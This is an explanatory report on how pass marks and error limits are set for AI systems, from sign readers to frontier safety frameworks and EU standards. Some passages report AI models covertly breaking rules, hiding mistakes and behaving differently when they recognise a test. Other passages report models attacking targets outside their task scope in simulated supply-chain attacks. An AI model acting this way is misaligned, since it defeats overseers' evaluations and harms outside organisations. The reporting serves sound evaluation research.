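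The German audit of the traffic sign reader had no margin and did not need one. The classifier named 78.7 per cent of 2,580 pictures correctly in simulated rain. Its sampling error, at 95 per cent confidence, is

1.96 × √(0.787 × 0.213 ÷ 2,580) = 0.016,

or 1.6 percentage points. The true accuracy in that simulated rain therefore lies between about 77 and 80 per cent, well below the mark of 90. Chance does not explain the fail, and anyone who disputes it has to dispute the rain or the mark.

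Tests of the most capable models often involve far fewer trials. The UK AI Security Institute has built a practice network, known as a cyber range, on which a model must carry out a 32-step attack. In April 2026 it reported that a model had completed all the steps in 3 of 10 runs. In May it reported 6 of 10 for a checkpoint saved later in training.

| Result | Completion rate | 95 per cent interval |
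|---|---|---|
| April 2026: 3 of 10 | 30% | 7 to 65% |
| May 2026: 6 of 10 | 60% | 26 to 88% |

The newer version may well be better, but these runs are weak evidence for it. If a single unchanged model completed 45 per cent of runs on average, two sets of ten runs would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. Ten runs are also too few to show whether either version is above or below a fixed threshold such as 50 per cent, because both intervals contain it. It would take about 150 runs to show reliably that a model with a true completion rate of 60 per cent is above 50 per cent.

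Ten runs can be enough if the limit is whether a model can complete the attack at all, because a single success shows that it can. The April result had already shown this. But ten runs without a success would still be consistent with a completion rate of up to 26 per cent, so a small test can hardly show that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

Repeated testing raises the risk of a false pass. If a developer submits 20 versions of a system, each exactly at the pass mark, and each test has a 5 per cent risk of a false pass, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore want auditors to control the risk over the whole family of tests. When a system has to meet several requirements at once, a bad system passes only if it gets a false pass on every requirement it misses, but false fails become more likely. A good system with a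 90 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent tests passes all of them only 35 per cent of the time.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

All these calculations assume that the tester draws inputs from the conditions of use, that failures are independent, and that the system in use is the one the tester examined. Strigini made this point about the RAND figures on a mailing list for safety engineers. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, calls them a straightforward inference that holds if neither the car nor the way people use it changes.

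Independence is the easiest assumption to check. A thousand prompts may turn out to be 20 questions, each in 50 wordings. If the chatbot responds the same way to every wording of a question, the tester has really run 20 tests, and a result with no failures is consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 14 per cent, instead of 0.3. The sign reader's pictures may not be independent either, because the German collection contains runs of 30 video frames of one sign. In the worst case, the 2,580 pictures would show only 86 separate signs. The sampling error would then be 8.7 points instead of 1.6, but the sign reader would still fail, because its true accuracy could be at most 87 per cent.

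Attackers break the assumption that a system will meet the same kinds of inputs in use as in testing. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, note that inputs built to deceive a system usually lie outside the range it meets in ordinary use, so a random sample hardly ever contains one. A system that reads signs could handle a million ordinary ones correctly and still misread every sign with a certain sticker on it. More random tests would not help, so the tester has to search for attacks.

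Updates break the assumption that the system stays the same. Nessler and colleagues warn that any change to a learned system can make it better or worse, and that only a new test can show which. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that most statistical models of debugging assume perfect repairs, although a bad repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removed. A cautious tester would therefore restart the count from zero after each update. A developer who updates a chatbot every two weeks and wants to show a failure rate below 0.01 per cent would then need 30,000 new conversations without a failure for each update. Restarting the count is unworkable for cars, and Waymo's 271 million driverless miles span many versions of its software.

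A model can also behave differently because it recognises the test. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness. In 2025 Needham and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use, and asked which were tests. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that if given a random test and a random real conversation, it would rate the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Models and people both found tests easier to spot when the model being tested was acting as an agent, using tools over many steps, than when it was chatting.

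Whether a model recognises a test matters only if this changes its behaviour, and there is evidence that it can. Also in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's model o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding a mistake, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model remarked more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Further experiments showed that such awareness reduced covert actions, so the researchers could not rule out that it accounted for part of the fall. Developers have since replaced both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with far more capable models, which are probably better at spotting tests.

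Test recognition can greatly weaken the bound given by the rule of three. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of test prompts and never misbehaves when it does. If it passes 1,000 prompts without a failure, only about 100 of them provide evidence about real use, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3 to 3 per cent. At ten million requests a day, that means up to 300,000 failures instead of 30,000. The tester can't simply correct for this, because the share of prompts the model recognises is unknown. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

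### Valid testing in a defined domain

Nessler and colleagues, the group in Linz and TÜV Austria, treat these assumptions as conditions that a developer must meet before a test counts. They ask for a definition of the application domain precise enough to draw random samples from, minimum performance requirements based on a risk analysis, and a statistical test on independent samples from that domain. They criticised the draft EU AI Act for demanding large amounts of documentation without setting any level of quality that a tester could check.

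Schweighofer and colleagues illustrate the domain definition with a system that detects scratches in the paint of metal parts. The developer first describes how the parts are made and where the system will work, then the technical conditions, such as camera resolution and permitted colours, and finally how to draw the sample. The sampling method can change what a score means. If 80 per cent of the parts are blue and 20 per cent red, a system that judges every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly scores 80 per cent on a simple random sample, but 50 per cent on a sample with equal numbers of each colour. A buyer therefore needs to know which sample the developer used, especially if all the buyer's parts are red.

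The samples also have to be new. Nessler and colleagues reject fixed test sets for certification because developers will learn what is in them, and that knowledge will influence training. They want the tester to draw the sample after training has finished. By this standard, the German audit could not have certified a commercial sign reader, since its pictures came from a collection that had been public for more than ten years. A carmaker would need thousands of signs filmed for each major version of its software. Nessler and colleagues accept that this is a lot of work and consider it unavoidable in many applications.

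This seems the soundest basis for a pass mark on a system with one job, though it doesn't extend to failure rates as low as one in a billion. It also depends on a written definition, because no developer can mathematically define every possible picture of a sign. Two readers may draw slightly different samples from that definition. Schweighofer and colleagues would therefore ask what an average informed user understands by it. They borrow this approach from product liability law, where courts ask what an average consumer would understand by a label.

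The approach is much harder to apply to general-purpose systems. Sifakis considers rigorous testing of large language models almost impossible, partly because there are no criteria for choosing a sample that covers natural language. That is too pessimistic for a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers. It can draw conversations at random from last month's traffic, subject to users' privacy, and give their opening messages to a new version. These messages come from real use and are harder for a model to recognise as a test than prompts a tester has made up.

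But the method covers only the first reply. What a user writes next depends on the chatbot's answer, so the rest of the old conversation no longer fits the new version. Nessler and colleagues likewise think testers can measure how an assistant responds to typical first prompts, but not what a determined user could get out of it by rephrasing and following up, because that user, like an attacker, is searching for a particular output. They suggest that the law should require only that an assistant doesn't produce unethical content nobody asked for, since random sampling can check this. Such a rule would protect a pupil who asks for help with homework but would not apply to somebody who asks for help with a weapon. For that case, testers still have to measure how many hours or attempts it takes to break the safeguards.

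## How developers decide that a general-purpose model has crossed a line

How hard a model's safeguards should be to break depends on what someone could do with the model after breaking them. A chatbot that could guide a beginner through making a nerve agent needs much stronger protection than one that can only repeat a school chemistry book. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models use capability thresholds to separate these cases.

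By the end of 2025, twelve developers had published policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks, on such risks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta use much the same method. Each describes a dangerous ability in words, runs tests that might indicate it, and leaves a few senior people to judge whether the model fits the description.

### From a description to a decision

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a new version of the company's policy in April. The policy itself, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, sets out a chain of steps. For one kind of cyber attack they go like this:

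1. Meta names a catastrophic outcome. Here, an AI system finds and exploits unknown flaws in popular software, causing large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.
2. It describes a threat scenario that could lead to the outcome. The system finds flaws that would take teams of human experts a month or more, for significantly less time or money than anyone could manage without advanced AI.
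3. It lists abilities that the model would need, such as reliably finding and exploiting flaws in large, real programs.
4. It tests the model before adding safeguards, with the tools that the model would have in use.
5. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign a level.

Meta rates a model's risk High if releasing the model could "substantially contribute" to any threat scenario. The rating is Critical if merely continuing to develop the model could do so, or if release could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk. All other models are Moderate or lower.

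The scenario specifies a month of expert work, but whether a model reaches the level depends on how "substantially" is interpreted. Suppose testers give a model ten programs, each with a flaw that took experts five weeks to find, and the model finds two of the flaws in a day. One officer might call that a substantial contribution, because an attacker needs only one flaw. The other might object that a tool that misses four out of five flaws is unreliable. Meta has no fixed set of tests to settle this, because it expects the right tests to change as models improve.

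Developers also state their conclusions in words rather than numbers. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that safeguards reduce the catastrophic risks of its model Muse Spark to "acceptable levels". Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* finds that these risk levels stay the same for a later version that reasons for longer and coordinates several agents.

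*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how the other companies decide. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes recommendations. The company's leaders can decide without the group, and the board can reverse their decision. Under the policy in force at Anthropic in 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided. Google DeepMind links its "Critical Capability Levels" to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defines neither "heightened" nor "severe".

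### What twelve frameworks put into numbers

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent overall, Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less on defining capability thresholds in numbers.

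Amazon scored 25 per cent on that criterion. Its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is "material uplift" that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. Uplift is the ability people gain from a model beyond what they could do with other tools, such as an internet search. Amazon explains that controlled trials can measure uplift by comparing a group that has the model with a group that doesn't, but it doesn't say how much uplift counts as material.

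Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 0 per cent. In the version of its framework that they assessed, Meta wrote that current tests did not allow "a fixed set of quantitative metrics" that would show when a model had crossed a threshold, and it relied on expert deliberation instead. Stelling and colleagues reply that Meta should still publish the tests and limits it currently uses, and could set them cautiously until better ones exist.

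These scores depend partly on using the right vocabulary. Amazon received a quarter of the marks for a term it didn't define, while Meta received none, although it explained why it had no definition. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, and that they assess whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. A company could therefore score well even if its published limit were far too high to catch anything dangerous. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped G42, which came third, to write its framework.

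Even the more numerical thresholds lack at least one thing that a rated load on a steel rod has:

| Developer | What the threshold measures | Limit | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | How much better people do with the model than without it | "Material" | A value for the limit |
| OpenAI | How fast AI models improve | Five times the pace of 2024, for several months | A unit of improvement |
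| Magic | Share of problems solved in a public coding test | 50 per cent | A known relation to harm |

OpenAI would cross its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research if it produced a "generational" improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. If that step took 20 weeks, the threshold is one such step every four weeks. But there is no agreed measure of a generation, so a reviewer who accepts a step half as large would find that the company had crossed the line at half the speed.

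The frameworks have even fewer numbers for safeguards. No company commits to a limit such as "fewer than 1 per cent of attacks succeed", and none scored above 10 per cent on this criterion.

Some companies put numbers on the harm they want to prevent. For OpenAI, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI sets a much lower threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither company states what probability of such an event it would accept, so these figures don't set a limit on risk, which depends on both severity and probability.

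### Whether to publish a number in advance

A published number makes it easier for outsiders to notice when a company changes its mind. The February 2025 draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber attacks, and the final framework in August left them out. Stelling and colleagues don't show that xAI left them out because of Grok 4's results. But anyone could compare the model's scores with the draft, and xAI would have avoided that embarrassment if it had published no numbers.

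Changes in verbal commitments are harder to assess. In its earlier policy, the *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta promised to "stop development" of a model that reached the Critical level if it could not reduce the risk. Under the new version, Meta will continue development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". The two rules may lead to the same decision, since a Critical risk that Meta cannot reduce is presumably unacceptable. But the new wording gives Meta more room to decide what is acceptable once it has a model it wants to finish.

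Precise wording can also make it easier to spot a change in policy. A week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic relaxed the security standard the model had to meet against theft by insiders. Stelling and colleagues could point this out because both versions of the policy described which kinds of insider the company had to defend against. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its whole policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, this time with an explanation.

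The argument against publishing numerical thresholds is that the tests are poor measures of danger. Magic, a company that builds coding models, set its threshold at 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems. But a harmless model could score 60 per cent, and a model trained on biology could be dangerous with a score of 10 per cent. An exact figure may give the false impression that somebody has found the point at which danger begins.

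A numerical threshold also gives the developer an exact score to aim for. Developers usually want high scores, but they benefit from a low one if a high one would oblige them to add expensive safeguards or delay a release. They could leave material similar to the test out of the training data, or run the test with poor tools. GPT-6 Astra's best scores on the same puzzle games differed by 37 points between two test harnesses, so a developer could get a convenient result without altering the model. Meta tries to prevent this by testing models before it adds safeguards and by looking for the upper limit of what they can do, but outsiders have to trust that it looked hard enough.

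Magic's policy suggests a way to get some of the benefit of a number without relying on it too heavily. If a model scored above 50 per cent, Magic had to run more detailed tests for dangerous abilities, and to halt further development if those tests weren't ready. Since a high score did not itself mean that a model was dangerous, the threshold only had to be low enough to give a warning in time, and a false alarm would lead to some extra testing. The weakness is that Magic's board may raise the figure if evidence emerges that stronger models are safe, so somebody still has to judge that evidence.

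There may not yet be a good number to publish for the final decision. Stelling and colleagues calculated the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice found in the industry on each criterion. It would get 75 per cent for governance, where companies can copy arrangements such as risk committees from banks and nuclear operators. It would get only 39 per cent for analysing and evaluating risk, for which they suggest the methods may not exist. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) likewise find no stable scientific consensus, and blame the pace of technological change.

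### Astra and the Critical level for cyber attacks

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether GPT-6 Astra's ability to carry out cyber attacks had reached Critical, the highest level in the company's framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-protected systems, all without human direction.

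The company reached its conclusion in stages:

| Date | OpenAI's conclusion about the Critical level |
|---|---|
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" that Astra has reached it |
| 18 August | It has "preliminary evidence" that Astra may meet it |
| 1 September | It believes that Astra meets it |

OpenAI made the first statement in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), after expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. The second is from its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By September the company had run further tests, and Astra became the first model it placed at this level.

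According to Reuters, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls as soon as it could not rule out that the model had reached the level. Waiting for proof would have taken 25 days, during which people inside the company would have been working with a model that might have been able to break into well-protected systems. Pausing before there is proof seems right for a severe risk, because missing a real danger could do far more harm than the delay from a false alarm.

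Whether OpenAI "cannot rule out" the level still depends on how low a probability it requires, which it has not stated. A company that requires a probability below 1 per cent will conclude that it cannot rule out the level much earlier than one that accepts anything below 20 per cent. The definition is also open to interpretation. If a model broke into 5 of 40 well-protected test systems, experts could disagree about whether five counts as "many".

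Reaching the Critical level required stronger safeguards during development and before release, but it did not stop the release. OpenAI began to offer Astra to a limited set of organisations two days after the announcement. What Astra may do when other people use it therefore depends on a second judgement, whether the safeguards are strong enough, and OpenAI's framework has no numerical limit for that either.

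### Chemical and biological weapons

In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached one chemical and biological level but not the next, which concerns novel weapons. This judgement appears in the model's system card, the report that accompanies a release.

Anthropic's claim about the higher level needs stronger evidence than its claim about the lower one, because an error about the higher level could leave the model with safeguards that are too weak, while an error about the lower level would give it safeguards it doesn't need. The claim about the higher level is also harder to test. Nobody can run a full trial of whether a model helps experts create a novel weapon, because a successful trial would produce one.

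Uplift is hard to measure even for novices and safer laboratory work. The best direct evidence is a randomised trial of 153 novices, which Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that resemble the work of making a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2 per cent of those with a model and 6.6 per cent of those without.

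Those percentages correspond to about 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. If two more people in the group with a model had finished, it would have been ahead. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with a model to 6 points better. The trial is therefore compatible both with models hindering novices and with models nearly doubling their success rate.

Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of the separate tasks, on most of which the group with a model did somewhat better. They estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Suppose a regulator had defined material uplift as a doubling. The verdict would depend on who had to prove what:

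- If the developer must add safeguards only once a trial has shown that uplift exceeds the limit, the models pass, because most of the interval lies below 2.
- If the developer must add safeguards until a trial has shown that uplift is below the limit, the models fail, because the interval extends above 2.

The same is true of any limit between 0.74 and 2.62, so choosing 1.5 instead of 2 would not settle the matter.

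*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tries to turn the wording of the companies' frameworks into test criteria. It interprets "material" uplift as uplift that is statistically significant and of meaningful magnitude. Statisticians can test for significance, but someone has to decide how large an uplift must be to count as meaningful.

The first condition also gives a developer who wants to stay below the threshold a reason to recruit few participants, because small trials seldom find a significant difference even when there is one. If 6.6 per cent of novices succeed without a model, a trial needs about 640 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, and about 3,300 to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 1.4 times that rate. A regulator who adopted this criterion would also have to set a minimum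 trial size.

Trials on that scale would be slow and expensive, and the models would probably be out of date before the results appeared. Those in the 2026 trial were more than six months old when Hong and colleagues published. The *Threshold Exceedance Framework* proposes a cheaper method, in which some people draft attack plans with the model, others draft them without it, and experts grade the plans. This allows more participants and gives a quicker answer. However, novices who can write a convincing plan may still fail in the laboratory, where most participants in the trial got stuck.

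### Acting outside the permitted scope

A model can also be dangerous because it does things nobody asked it to do. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported how often models in a simulated environment carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other organisations install. The targets were outside the scope of the task. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, without OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse, completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

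By this measure Astra is almost five times as bad as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's test of whether models exceed their permitted target ranked them in the opposite order, with rates of 48 per cent for Sol and zero for Astra. Under a limit of 10 per cent, only Sol would have passed the institute's test and only Astra would have passed OpenAI's.

The tests' results may differ because they count different things. OpenAI counted any step beyond the permitted target, whereas the institute counted completed attacks, which require skill as well as inclination. Suppose both models attempted the attack in 40 per cent of the institute's runs. If Sol succeeded in 16 per cent of its attempts and Astra in 73 per cent, the results would almost exactly match those the institute reported, although neither model was more inclined to break the rules. The tests also used different situations, and a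 model that has learned to stay within the boundary in one kind of task may cross it in another.

There is no agreed limit to compare these figures with. A limit based on human standards would be strict, since a security tester who attacked an outside company in one job out of sixteen, Sol's rate, would soon lose their job. But the attacks were simulated, and a model that recognised the simulation might have behaved differently with real targets. A regulator would have to decide how much to allow for this possible difference before setting a limit on the simulated rate.

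OpenAI faced this kind of decision with Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the model's public release, planned for October. According to Reuters, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

That account uses "reliably" as its standard, which implies a rate without specifying one. If a developer's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day, even a model that stays within scope in 99.9 per cent of them would go out of scope 100 times, and any of those times could be another break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

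## What laws and standards require when there is no agreed number

Legislators use much the same kind of wording as developers. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. High-risk systems include AI used in education, policing and public services, and AI in products such as MRI scanners. Separate EU law governs the approval of cars, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

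An assessor in late 2026 will not find a pass mark in the Act, and the standards that should explain "appropriate" are unfinished.

### The standards behind "appropriate"

In EU product law, legislators normally set the required result, for example that a lift must not fall, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write the technical detail. Once the European Commission lists one of these harmonised standards in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the law. A company may choose not to follow the standard, but then it must show in another way that it complies.

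Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe that this has worked for many traditional products but expect it to work less well for AI. They think the accuracy standard will tell providers how to choose, measure and document metrics, but let them decide what level is acceptable. European standards bodies usually avoid hard questions of value. AI also has very diverse uses, and scientists have not agreed on acceptable error rates for them.

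The Act sets no pass mark, but it requires providers to list their metrics, justify them, and state the expected accuracy both overall and for particular groups of people. The provider of a melanoma detector that is right 99.85 per cent of the time but misses half the melanomas would have to explain why accuracy was the right metric. An assessor could reject that explanation without having a threshold of their own. But most providers assess themselves, so the first outsider to read the explanation may be a market inspector, after the product is on sale.

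During 2026, the committee apparently moved accuracy from Part 2 of the standard to a new Part 4. Part 2, a draft called prEN 18229-2, originally covered both accuracy and robustness. Its title still named both in ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), the Serbian standards body's entry, which shows the draft finishing its committee stage in May 2026. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, gave the title of Part 2 as "Transparency". The German entry, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has the old title above a summary about transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes Part 4 as covering accuracy alone, and DIN records that work on it began on 4 August 2026. None of these entries shows where robustness went.

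EU legislators have postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The extra time may not be enough to finish the standards. DIN began work on Part 2 in September 2025 and expects a public draft in January 2027, 16 months later. At that pace, a draft of Part 4 would appear in December 2027, when the first duties begin, though the committee can probably reuse text from the old Part 2.

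Standards work on cybersecurity is further ahead. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that a draft standard, prEN 18282, was open for public comment from May to July 2026. According to CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), the draft provides objective criteria for deciding whether a measure against a weakness achieves its goal. However, an objective criterion need not be a number. For example, "The provider has searched the training data for planted examples" is objective, but a provider can meet it with a poor search.

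*Assessing High-Risk Systems* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) offers an interim guide that matches the Act's articles to checks. For robustness against attacks, the assessor examines whether the provider has carried out adversarial testing. The German sign reader would satisfy this check because its team did that testing, even though it misread almost four in five signs under attack.

### Road vehicles

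The international standards body ISO published its specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. In the introduction to a draft from that August, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), the committee wrote that AI has too many uses and changes too fast for detailed general requirements that would ensure an acceptably low remaining risk. It said manufacturers should instead build a safety argument for each project. The published edition has clauses on quantitative targets and on designing thresholds, so the argument can include numbers, but the manufacturer has to derive them.

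Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, shows how, in an example written for the British Standards Institution. The system finds stop signs in video. Hawkins starts from a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, considers how many frames the car needs and how far away it must start braking, and arrives at requirements such as these:

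- The system detects stop signs in 95 per cent of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
- Its mean average precision is at least 0.90. This score combines precision, recall and how well the system locates each sign in the picture.

These illustrative figures show how much can go wrong when one measure is translated into another. A system could meet the 95 per cent requirement by detecting 19 out of 20 signs in every frame and never detecting the twentieth. A car that passes 50 stop signs in 1,000 miles would then miss two or three of them.

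Meeting the limit on mean average precision doesn't guarantee even that much. A detector that finds 90 per cent of signs, places them perfectly and never raises a false alarm scores 0.90 and passes, but it fails the 95 per cent requirement. Hawkins says the developer must justify choosing 0.90 by showing that it satisfies the other requirements. By this arithmetic, the justification would fail, and the developer would have to raise the limit or check recall separately.

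Hawkins also wants the system to spot signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver. In the example, the system keeps its score of 0.90 on pictures altered with a haze setting of up to 0.5. Engineers would still have to match that setting to visibility in metres to tell a driver when to take over.

The permissible number of missed signs comes from an earlier analysis of the whole vehicle, which ISO/PAS 8800 leaves to other standards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already broken the vehicle's risk limit down into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. ISO 21448, one of the other standards, defines an acceptance criterion for the risk and a validation target for showing that the criterion is met. But *Uncertainty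 Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) points out that it uses "performance targets" for parts of the system without defining the term.

The specification is even less detailed for language models in cars. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds only a few short sections on whether a system's behaviour matches human values. One method suggested there is to specify the values, which for a language model could mean writing them into its instructions, but those instructions would not provide an error rate.

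### BSI's catalogues

The *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025), from the German cyber-security authority BSI, suggests test methods and tools and describes how to apply them. A second BSI catalogue gives federal offices non-binding guidance on generative AI. A consultant quoted in usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* (2025) notes that neither defines thresholds and that both demand a great deal of personal responsibility from the organisations that use them. Her firm sells help with that work, but BSI's older *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* similarly explains that an audit report does not by itself show that a service's performance or robustness is appropriate for a given use. Customers must evaluate that themselves and bear any remaining risk.

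BSI published the draft of its general criteria, called A5, in July 2026 and, according to usd's *A5* (2026), invited comments until the end of August. Criteria meant for every application can hardly set an error rate, because a rate that suits a film recommender would be unacceptable for a sign reader. Auditors would follow ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking a company's statements against stated criteria. An auditor using this standard can confirm that a bank set an error limit of 2 per cent and met it, but not that 2 per cent was low enough. BSI's automotive guideline likewise explains how to derive criteria rather than setting a limit.

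### Laws that count computing and casualties

Some laws do contain numbers. They count things that officials can count without agreeing on what good behaviour is.

| Law | What it counts | Limit | What the limit decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Operations used in training | 10²⁵ | Whether the law presumes a "systemic risk" |
| California's SB 53 | Harm from a single incident | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Whether a risk counts as catastrophic |
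| DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance | Effects of a computer failure | For example, 100,000 clients, 24 hours or €100,000 | Whether the failure is serious enough to report |

A developer can calculate how many operations training will take before it starts. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. The provider must then test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider may argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission may also designate smaller models for the same requirements.

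The number of operations used to train a model is a poor guide to its behaviour. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each of the model's internal numbers and each word fragment it reads. A model with 100 billion internal numbers stays under the limit if it reads 16 trillion fragments and exceeds it at 17 trillion, though users would hardly notice the difference. The count also stays the same when a developer removes a model's safeguards or runs it in a better harness. The count is still useful for deciding, early and with little effort, which developers' models need close testing. SB 53 uses training compute for the same purpose, with a limit ten times higher.

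SB 53's casualty figures set the size of disaster that developers must plan for, but not its acceptable probability, and victims can be counted only after a catastrophe has happened. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes harms that such rules miss, such as a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users, which falls below both of SB 53's limits. The law also considers each incident separately, so it cannot add up many small harms. The paper's example is the chatbot Grok, which at its peak produced about 6,700 sexualised or otherwise non-consensual fake images of people an hour, each of which might rate as moderate harm. DORA, by contrast, requires financial firms to combine related incidents that have the same cause.

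Gomez and colleagues reached these conclusions by discussing ten incidents using criteria they had designed themselves. This method can expose a gap in a rule, but it can't show how many incidents the rule would miss in practice.

### A limit the provider sets for itself

In most cases, then, the provider has to propose the number. If the provider writes down the limit and the reasons for it, an assessor can challenge them. But the provider could test the system first and then justify a limit the system already meets, such as a pass mark of 95 per cent after a score of 96.2 per cent. An assessor should therefore ask for proof that the limit was set before the test.

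Organisations often write down no limit at all. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026) studied how a public body accepted a classification system based on machine learning. The project documents contained 61 criteria, mostly technical metrics and checks that the software ran, and only one recorded an expert's judgement of the content. Interviews revealed the judgements that had decided the matter, including the need for political endorsement. The participants had never formalised any of their 17 criteria for success. This is a single case, but a later auditor would not have found the reason for the decision in the documents.

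Comparing a new system with an earlier version avoids the need for an absolute limit. French railway engineers have long required a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. The comparison works if the old system was acceptable and the tester keeps the same questions, judge and harness. Ziosi and colleagues note that mature industries compare against a stable baseline, while frontier AI developers use various baselines.

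The comparison takes many tests. A tester needs about 7,700 conversations with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that a chatbot's rate of harmful answers has risen from 1 to 1.5 per cent. Small declines also add up. If each new version may be 5 per cent worse than the last, the tenth may be 63 per cent worse than the original. Comparing every version with the same fixed reference prevents this, as long as the reference still does the same job.

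### A safety case for the sign reader

A safety case combines such pieces of evidence in one argument. In the earlier example of a car that sets its own speed from the signs it reads, the camera could misread at most 0.5 per cent of signs to stay within the invented limit of one serious injury in 10 million hours. If it misreads 1.5 per cent, it fails on the test score alone, so the manufacturer adds a check against a digital map. The check catches four in five of the misreadings that would have caused an unsafe speed. The camera may then misread five times as many signs, or 2.5 per cent, so its rate of 1.5 per cent is acceptable.

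| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The injury limit is tolerable | A decision by the transport ministry | The manufacturer proposed it and nobody else examined it |
| The camera misreads at most 2.5% of signs | 45 errors on 3,000 newly filmed signs | All the signs come from one region |
| Without the map, one misreading in 100 would cause an unsafe speed | Records of test drives | The drives avoided difficult roads |
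| The map check misses at most one in five of those misreadings | 13 misses when engineers fed in 100 wrong readings | The map is out of date |
| One unsafe speed in 10,000 seriously injures someone | Crash statistics and simulation | Nobody records speeding that hurts no one |
| The car reads signs only in conditions that the tests covered | A sensor that returns control to the driver in heavy rain | Spray from a lorry on a road that is merely damp |

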